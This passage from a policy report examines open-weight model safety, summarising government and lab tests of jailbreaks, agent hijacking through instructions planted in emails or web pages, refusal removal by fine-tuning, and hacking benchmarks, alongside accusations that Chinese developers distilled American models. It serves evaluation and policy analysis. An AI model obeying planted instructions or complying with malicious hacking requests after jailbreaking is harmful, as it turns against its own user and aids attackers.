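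The objection shows that distilled models can have safeguards, but it does not restore the protection window, because further fine-tuning can remove the added refusals too. Tamper resistance requires separate work beyond training on the teacher's answers. China Unicom also published its safer versions of DeepSeek's student models for anyone to download, but a misuser can still choose the versions that DeepSeek released first.

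## Tests of the open models that have been released

Most of the student models in those experiments had fewer than 70 billion parameters. The open models that a malicious user would try first are usually much larger. Since early 2025, government institutes and independent researchers have tested how well several of these larger models perform dangerous tasks and how readily they comply with harmful requests.

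### DeepSeek's 2025 models

In September 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built the others privately with universities and federal agencies. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so the results apply to the models anyone can download.

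The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past refusal training, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

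CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which it defines as an attack that plants malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a website, to divert the agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. This is a serious flaw for businesses that use the model, but it matters less for misuse by people who download the model, because the victim of a hijacking is the model's own user.

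Even the jailbreak result overstates how much protection the American models would give once downloaded, because a model can resist jailbreaks well and still have no tamper resistance. Three of the four are closed, so users cannot download and retrain them. The fourth, gpt-oss, is open, and OpenAI's own researchers trained its refusal rate down to almost zero.

The comparison also doesn't separate nationality from openness. To find out whether Chinese releases are unusually easy to misuse, CAISI would have had to compare them mainly with open models from other countries. CAISI was carrying out a presidential plan that directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that "American AI dominates".

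### Safeguards in the 2026 releases

DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, looked much safer when tested with direct requests. *Security Stress Test*, by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, found that it refused every harmful request made this way, but that 98–100% succeeded under adversarial testing, in subjects including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Because results depend so much on the method, refusal rates from different tests cannot be ranked against each other.

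GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did better on some tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested it with 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. But when CAISI's software tailored attacks to each model, American closed models withstood more rounds than GLM-5.2 did.

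The refusals depended heavily on how the request was framed. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), without stating a malicious purpose. The model never refused in up to 300 messages per task. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

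CAISI tested the American models with their developers' separate filters switched on and GLM-5.2 with no filters, since a person running it at home would have none. This fairly compares what each kind of user faces, but it may exaggerate the difference in how the models themselves behave, because some of the American models' caution could come from the filters.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in July 2026 that safeguards barely interfered with its hacking tests of open models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that month, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks.

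All these tests left the models' refusal training in place. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals as well as try to persuade it to comply.

### What the released models can do

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, in CAISI's judgement. It came close to the best closed models on mathematics and science questions but was well behind them on hacking and on unfamiliar programming work. The table gives scores in percent:

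| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Public software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Private software problems (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
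| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Of these tests, ExploitBench is the closest to real misuse. It covers 41 recent flaws in the software that the Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch for the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones reached across all the flaws, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code.

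UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious milestone, running the attacker's own code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20. GLM-5.2's score was 2.6 points higher than in CAISI's own assessment that month, so small differences between separate reports mean little.

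The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which the institutes take as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. Real networks may be harder, because the simulation has a deliberately built route through it, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

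Open models are also cheaper to use for this. UK AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A misuser who wants to run the model privately needs suitable hardware, which is an obstacle for the largest models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on one specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot has since released, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights alone would take up 1.4 terabytes and require at least 18 such chips.

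The evidence on biology is much more limited. CAISI's biological test of GLM-5.2 scored how fully the model answered but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look more dangerous than one that refused. UK AISI tested only hacking and warns against inferring other capabilities from its results.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

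Evaluators usually express the gap between closed and open models as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that performs about as well. A developer that released a tamper-resistant open model as capable as the best closed ones could expect its safeguards to offer protection for roughly this long. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from two months to about eight, even for the same model.

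CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks that it had committed to in advance. To combine them, it used a method designed for school examinations, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, based on which tasks each model solves. It then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro's odds are about 14 times lower (10^(460/400)), which gives it a 7% chance. CAISI found V4 Pro's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

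DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it about two months behind the frontier. CAISI found that the model did worse on tests absent from DeepSeek's report. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 60%, though they were five points apart on the public SWE-bench Verified. On private abstract reasoning puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 63%.

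Epoch AI measured how far open models as a group lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months. They used a generous rule, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. They warn that both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

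| Evaluator | Open model | Tasks | Performs like | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | benchmarks DeepSeek reported | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | five domains combined | GPT-5 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | all domains combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
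| UK AISI | V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | simulated networks | below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 |
| Epoch AI | best available each day | general index | varies | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |

UK AISI estimates that the open models lag by four to seven months. This slightly understates the lag for V4 Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older and already behind the best at hacking. The institute treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

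It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On hacking, it has shrunk from the six to ten months that UK AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's general lag has grown slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, which is listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

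A reasonable summary of these figures is that open models lag frontier models by about four to eight months in general ability and hacking. None of them measures the lag for biological weapons, which a developer would need to know to decide whether tamper resistance is worth the effort there.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testing a model as released underestimates what a determined attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might who could not build such a model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, relevant data and several million dollars' worth of computing power.

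OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. For biology, they trained it further with a web browser and a mixture of public and internal datasets. They also used o3, a stronger OpenAI model, to insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

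The biological training worked fairly well, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web. The retrained model was generally the most capable open model on OpenAI's biological tests, but o3 beat it on all except one, and it remained worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols. On four further tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did on average about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

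Training the model for hacking achieved very little. Its failures mostly came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which more practice on puzzles did not fix. It solved none of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a full simulated attack in The Last Ones, though that network differs from OpenAI's, so the results are not directly comparable.

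The researchers also tried to distil hacking skill by fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions written by a precursor of o3, but it did not improve. This is one of the few published attempts to distil a dangerous skill into a model that already reasons well. The result fits the expectation that such a model gains less from distillation than the students in the 2025 mathematics experiments did, but it comes from a single attempt with solutions to fewer than 264 puzzles.

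OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results in its release decision. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model stayed below "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for models that could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained gpt-oss on most tests.

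Both conclusions supported release, so the existence of DeepSeek's, Moonshot's and Alibaba's models was not the only justification. The comparison probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, because OpenAI had not retrained the other open models in the same way, and an attacker could have improved them too. Like Tse and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because small increases can add up.

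The study also shows why models have to be compared task by task. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and a Qwen3 Thinking model from July 2025 scores 145.8, with overlapping margins of error. Yet on OpenAI's test of troubleshooting real laboratory protocols, gpt-oss beat the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models even before the extra training.

### Who has adopted tamper resistance

OpenAI studied tampering more than most open developers, but it does not claim in its documentation that gpt-oss resists tampering. According to the model card, OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data and trained the model to refuse, but it acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues mention methods for stopping users from retraining a model towards certain tasks, but only as something that future releases will probably need.

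Data filtering made O'Brien and colleagues' models tamper-resistant and could in principle have done the same for gpt-oss, but OpenAI cut several biological datasets only by about half, which left plenty of biology to learn from. To check the filtering's effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biological data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, the two scored about the same on biology.

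Casper and colleagues' review of 2025 models and Hossain and colleagues' tampering tests suggest that other developers, both American and Chinese, did no better. Open-weight models released in 2025 therefore generally lacked tamper resistance, whether or not American companies accuse their developers of distillation.

That review does not cover 2026 models, and developers may have changed their practice for them. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on safeguards of any kind.

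If hardly any developer adds tamper resistance, distillation is not why open releases lack it. Under current practice, a company that stopped training on Claude's or GPT's outputs would still publish weights that others could easily retrain.

### Why test results cannot identify distillation

Some commentators have tried to infer how a model was trained from its test results. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. Graphistry's researchers suggested that the model might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. A few weeks later, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3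 did badly at writing exploits.

Distillation could in theory explain both results, if student models learn a teacher's routine skills more easily than its most advanced ones. But if a strong score and a weak score both count as signs of distillation, neither is good evidence for it. A developer with capable engineers and fewer chips than its American rivals might produce the same pattern without training on another developer's outputs.

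The gap between open models' scores on public and private benchmarks is just as ambiguous. Epoch AI thinks open developers may tune their models more aggressively towards public tests. Training on a teacher's answers to problems like those in the public tests would have a similar effect, and a developer could do both.

Weak safeguards are also poor evidence that a model was distilled. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than the DeepSeek models, but that may only mean that Z.ai put more work into refusal training. The institutes had only the finished versions of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they could not compare the models before and after distillation, as researchers did with DeepSeek's smaller student models.

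## Account records and the accusations against DeepSeek and others

The company that runs a closed teacher model has server records of which accounts sent questions, how many they sent and what they asked, whereas outside testers see only the finished student model. Since January 2025, American companies have cited such records to accuse Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation. Three American security agencies made similar accusations in September 2026, and the Chinese government rejected them.

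An accusation bears on the protection window only if someone collected the teacher's answers as training data for the accused developer, the developer trained a released model on them, and the training made that model noticeably better at a harmful task or brought its release forward. Account records can be strong evidence of collection and fairly strong evidence of who was behind it. But the training happens on the accused developer's machines, which the accuser normally can't see.

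### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

After DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that it had investigated DeepSeek among other companies. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published its records.

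The date fits the accusation, since DeepSeek was then developing V3 and R1. But OpenAI was already hiding o1's reasoning traces, so the accounts would mostly have received final answers and summaries. These would have contained little of the long step-by-step reasoning that R1 became known for, though DeepSeek could have used them to check its own data or to teach a model to follow instructions.

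DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with the referees' comments and DeepSeek's answers. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The researchers acknowledged that web pages in V3's pretraining data included answers written by those models, but said they had not added such text on purpose.

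Referees check a paper's methods and claims, but they don't normally audit a company's training data or account activity. One of the eight referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had never trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them, because other groups had reproduced its method with good results. R1-Zero's scores support this view. However, a developer can use outputs it doesn't need, and DeepSeek's denial covered only OpenAI's reasoning examples. It did not cover Claude or Gemini, the use of a teacher to grade answers, or later DeepSeek models.

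Some critics have treated it as settled that DeepSeek used distillation. Mahmood stated in written testimony to a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack, and that DeepSeek's own paper described using "external data" to improve the model. But external data could be web pages, textbooks or public problem sets, so that description is not an admission of distillation.

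OpenAI raised the subject again on 12 February 2026 in a letter to the House committee on competition with China. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, quote its claim that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had been developing ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways". DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

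These claims are more specific than the ones from 2025. If OpenAI is right about the code, the code is good evidence of intent, because a developer that only wanted to compare its model with ChatGPT would have no reason to write software for distillation. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington institute that favours a hard line on China, treats the letter as new evidence that DeepSeek kept collecting outputs throughout the previous year. The quoted passages do not show how many outputs DeepSeek collected or which of its models were trained on them. OpenAI was also lobbying. Its letter about the "stakes for American-led, democratic AI" went to lawmakers who were considering how to restrict Chinese competitors.

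### Google's unnamed culprits

Google published its own findings on the day of OpenAI's letter. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini return its full reasoning instead of a summary. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks in languages other than English, so Google inferred that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in those languages. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. If so, whoever ran it gained far fewer than 100,000 useful examples.

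Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) points out that Google's account comes from its own quarterly assessment of threats to its products, which presents Google as both victim and hero. Google gives little evidence that an outsider could check.

In its report, Google also accuses no particular developer, attributing the attempts to researchers and private companies "all over the world". Yet Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* states that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said in February that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property, and Mahmood cites Google's report for a similar claim. Google may have suspected Chinese developers, but its report is not evidence against any of them.

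### Anthropic's February disclosure

Eleven days later, Anthropic did name companies. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and divided them between three developers:

| Developer | Exchanges | Share of the total | What the requests were for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.9% | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
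| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 20.5% | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, image understanding |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 78.5% | coding and tool use |

Anthropic attributes each campaign "with high confidence". Its evidence includes internet addresses, technical data attached to requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same users. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of requests with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

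Links to individual people are the strongest part of this evidence, because an internet address or a payment card may belong to a reseller with many customers. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests, so some of the 16 million exchanges could have come from other people using the same accounts. Nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how many, because the company has not released the records.

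Heavy, repetitive use can have other explanations. Developers test their rivals' models by running thousands of similar questions, often several times each, and programmers' software agents can send hundreds of requests in a day. Anthropic's best evidence against these explanations is the content of the requests. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. Developers need that to build a training set of reasoning traces, but not to run a benchmark.

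### What 150,000 exchanges could teach

DeepSeek was the best-known company on Anthropic's list but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who writes about open models, argued at the time that so few exchanges would have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's main models.

The 150,000 exchanges are 150 times the size of the s1 training set and nearly nine times that of Bespoke-32B's, and both of those sets greatly improved their student models' performance in mathematics. But they are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek generated with its own models for R1 and its students. If each exchange were as long as one of those examples, the 150,000 would contain about 0.8 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3.

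DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were enough to teach a model a particular skill, especially if DeepSeek chose the questions well, but too few to account for much of its models' knowledge. Only some would have been examples of reasoning, because the exchanges served at least three purposes. In some, Claude graded an answer, and the result may have been a single score. Others involved reworded political questions, which teach a model which subjects to avoid.

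Anthropic doesn't say when the exchanges took place, and they can't be tied to a particular DeepSeek model. It also doesn't estimate how much the exchanges improved any of the three companies' models. Its claim that Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on American models therefore goes beyond its published evidence, which is about the collection of model outputs.

MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are harder to dismiss, because even if only one in ten made a usable example, the company would have had more examples than DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Anthropic caught this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so the campaign is also the clearest case of a developer collecting answers while preparing a model.

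### The much larger counts of September 2026

Anthropic published new figures in *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which accuses seven Chinese developers. The table gives the report's minimum counts for five of them, with daily averages calculated from its dates. The report gives no totals for the other two, MiniMax and SenseTime.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
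|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 864,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have exceeded its entire February count in a little over four hours. The argument that it collected too little to matter may have held for its earlier models, but it no longer holds for models trained after July 2026.

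Anthropic's figures for Alibaba also rose quickly. In June, Lawfare reports, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, the average after 5 June would have to be about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic puts the daily peak at nearly 3 million, but some of the increase may be older traffic that Anthropic only later linked to Alibaba. The account numbers are harder to compare because Anthropic counted more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts in June, but in September described two main pools and gave the size of only the first, nearly 5,000 accounts. It said Alibaba moved its traffic to the second pool after Anthropic banned the first. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its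 Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Internazionale.

Not all of the exchanges are training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. But customers' requests may be about anything, and a developer choosing training data would probably discard many of the exchanges.

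Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic counted 770,609 of these cleanup exchanges in ten days in June, and the same piece of reasoning could appear in the total more than once. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude to improve them, and also used Claude to write both sides of invented conversations between a programmer and a model. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's chats with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably so that MiniMax could keep the conversations.

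Anthropic is more explicit here than in February about what happened to the outputs. It says that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into supervised fine-tuning data and used it in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic may have learned some of this from the accused companies' own requests, since their engineers also used Claude as a programming assistant. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Such requests would reveal much more than traffic counts, and if Anthropic published some of them, outsiders could judge whether the outputs were used in training.

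### The attempt to distil hacking skill

Most of the requests were for ordinary programming and reasoning, but Z.ai's involved hacking, which makes them the most relevant to misuse. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers built hacking puzzles from public lists of software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's best model. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. They had first tried Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time, but gave up because its safeguards against hacking requests interfered.

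This is evidence that at least one open-weight developer deliberately tried to distil a capability that attackers could use. Defenders need the same capability, and Anthropic presents no evidence that Z.ai wanted its customers to attack anyone. Anthropic also doesn't report how much GLM-5.3 improved. OpenAI's attempt to distil hacking solutions into gpt-oss produced no improvement, but it used fewer than 264 puzzles, and Z.ai may have had many more.

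Anthropic's broader claim about the other campaigns is that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. It cites internal research, which it says also found "significant uplift" in programming and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected.

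If this is right, a developer could make its model more dangerous by distilling only software engineering. The result would be consistent with the idea that better reasoning helps a model use scientific knowledge it already has. But Anthropic doesn't give scores, name the models or describe the tests, so readers can't tell whether the student was a small model with little reasoning training, which would have had a lot to gain, or one as strong as Qwen 3.7. In February, Anthropic said Claude's safeguards were unlikely to survive distillation, but it now says flatly that they "do not transfer". The published experiments on refusals fit the February wording better.

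### The agencies' attributions

The American government had been making accusations since the spring. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 2026 White House memo in which science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, the State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, so the cable may have added little independent evidence.

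The most detailed government statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) released on 8 September as AA26-251A (WaterISAC, *Joint Advisory*, 2026). The agencies accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

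The agencies appear to have had more than Anthropic's records, since they accuse StepFun, which Anthropic doesn't mention, and list models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They say Z.AI distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic also says Z.AI targeted Opus 4.8, but this may not be independent confirmation. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so both accounts may rest on the same logs.

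The agencies support their attributions with lists of companies, teacher models and skills, but publish no records, counts by company or explanation of how they know. Governments often withhold such details to protect their sources. Readers then have to rely on the agencies' reputation and on checking the published claims against known facts. Some of the claims are inconsistent with those facts.

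### Teachers that appeared after their students

The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek first released those models. DeepSeek later published updated versions under the same names, so the fair comparison is with every version:

| DeepSeek model | Release | Listed teachers first available by then |
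|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | no others |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI never released models with exactly those names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

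Later DeepSeek versions could explain most of the list. R1-0528 could have learned from Claude 3.7 or Gemini 2.5, and V3.1 from Grok 4. Some of the gaps are very short. Claude Sonnet 4 came out six days before R1-0528, and GPT-5 two weeks before V3.1. But the list conflicts with the agencies' own dates, whichever DeepSeek version is considered. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of the year, in the ordinary sense of that phrase. The first full DeepSeek release that could have learned from Sonnet 4.5 is V3.2, in December.

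The most likely explanation is careless drafting. The agencies may have taken a list of every American model that DeepSeek queried during 2025 and attached it to DeepSeek's two best-known models. They seem to have made a similar mistake with MiniMax. They list Gemini 3 Pro among the teachers for MiniMax's M2, but M2 was released in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. A later version, M2.1, could have used Gemini 3 Pro.

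Moonshot's list also oddly includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that anyone can download and whose licence allows training on its outputs, and GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than a year before the campaign supposedly began in mid-2025. These entries suggest that the agencies collected model names from some technical source, such as code or account logs, without checking what each one meant. They don't prove that Moonshot did nothing wrong with the other models.

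These errors matter most for the accusation about the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Of the teachers that the agencies clearly identify, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time to train R1, and neither was a reasoning model. The skills they list include legal work, writing, question answering and acting as a coach or assistant, but not mathematics or competitive programming, where R1 had its best results. Although the agencies also accuse DeepSeek of targeting reasoning in general, their list is better evidence that DeepSeek used American models to improve its later assistants than that it copied R1's reasoning from them.

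### Whether distillation was the core of the strategy

The agencies also claim that distillation is "not a supplement" to the six companies' development work but the "critical core of it". They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale can indicate how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much the data improved their models. Billions of tokens is a large fine-tuning set but a tiny fraction of a pretraining set, and the agencies don't compare any model trained on the outputs of American models with one trained without them.

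The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. Buying the outputs would also add little to the total. At $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000, which is less than 5% of $5.6 million. The agencies have a better argument if they mean the research that DeepSeek avoided by having a teacher model, but they don't estimate what that research would have cost.

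A commentary in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, draws on the same evidence as the agencies. According to the commentary, the February disclosures make it clear that engineering alone did not produce China's efficiency gains. That claim is weaker than "critical core" and easier to defend, since MiniMax and Moonshot would be unlikely to have made millions of exchanges if they had found the results useless. But it would be true whether distillation contributed a few weeks' progress or most of a year's.

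### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

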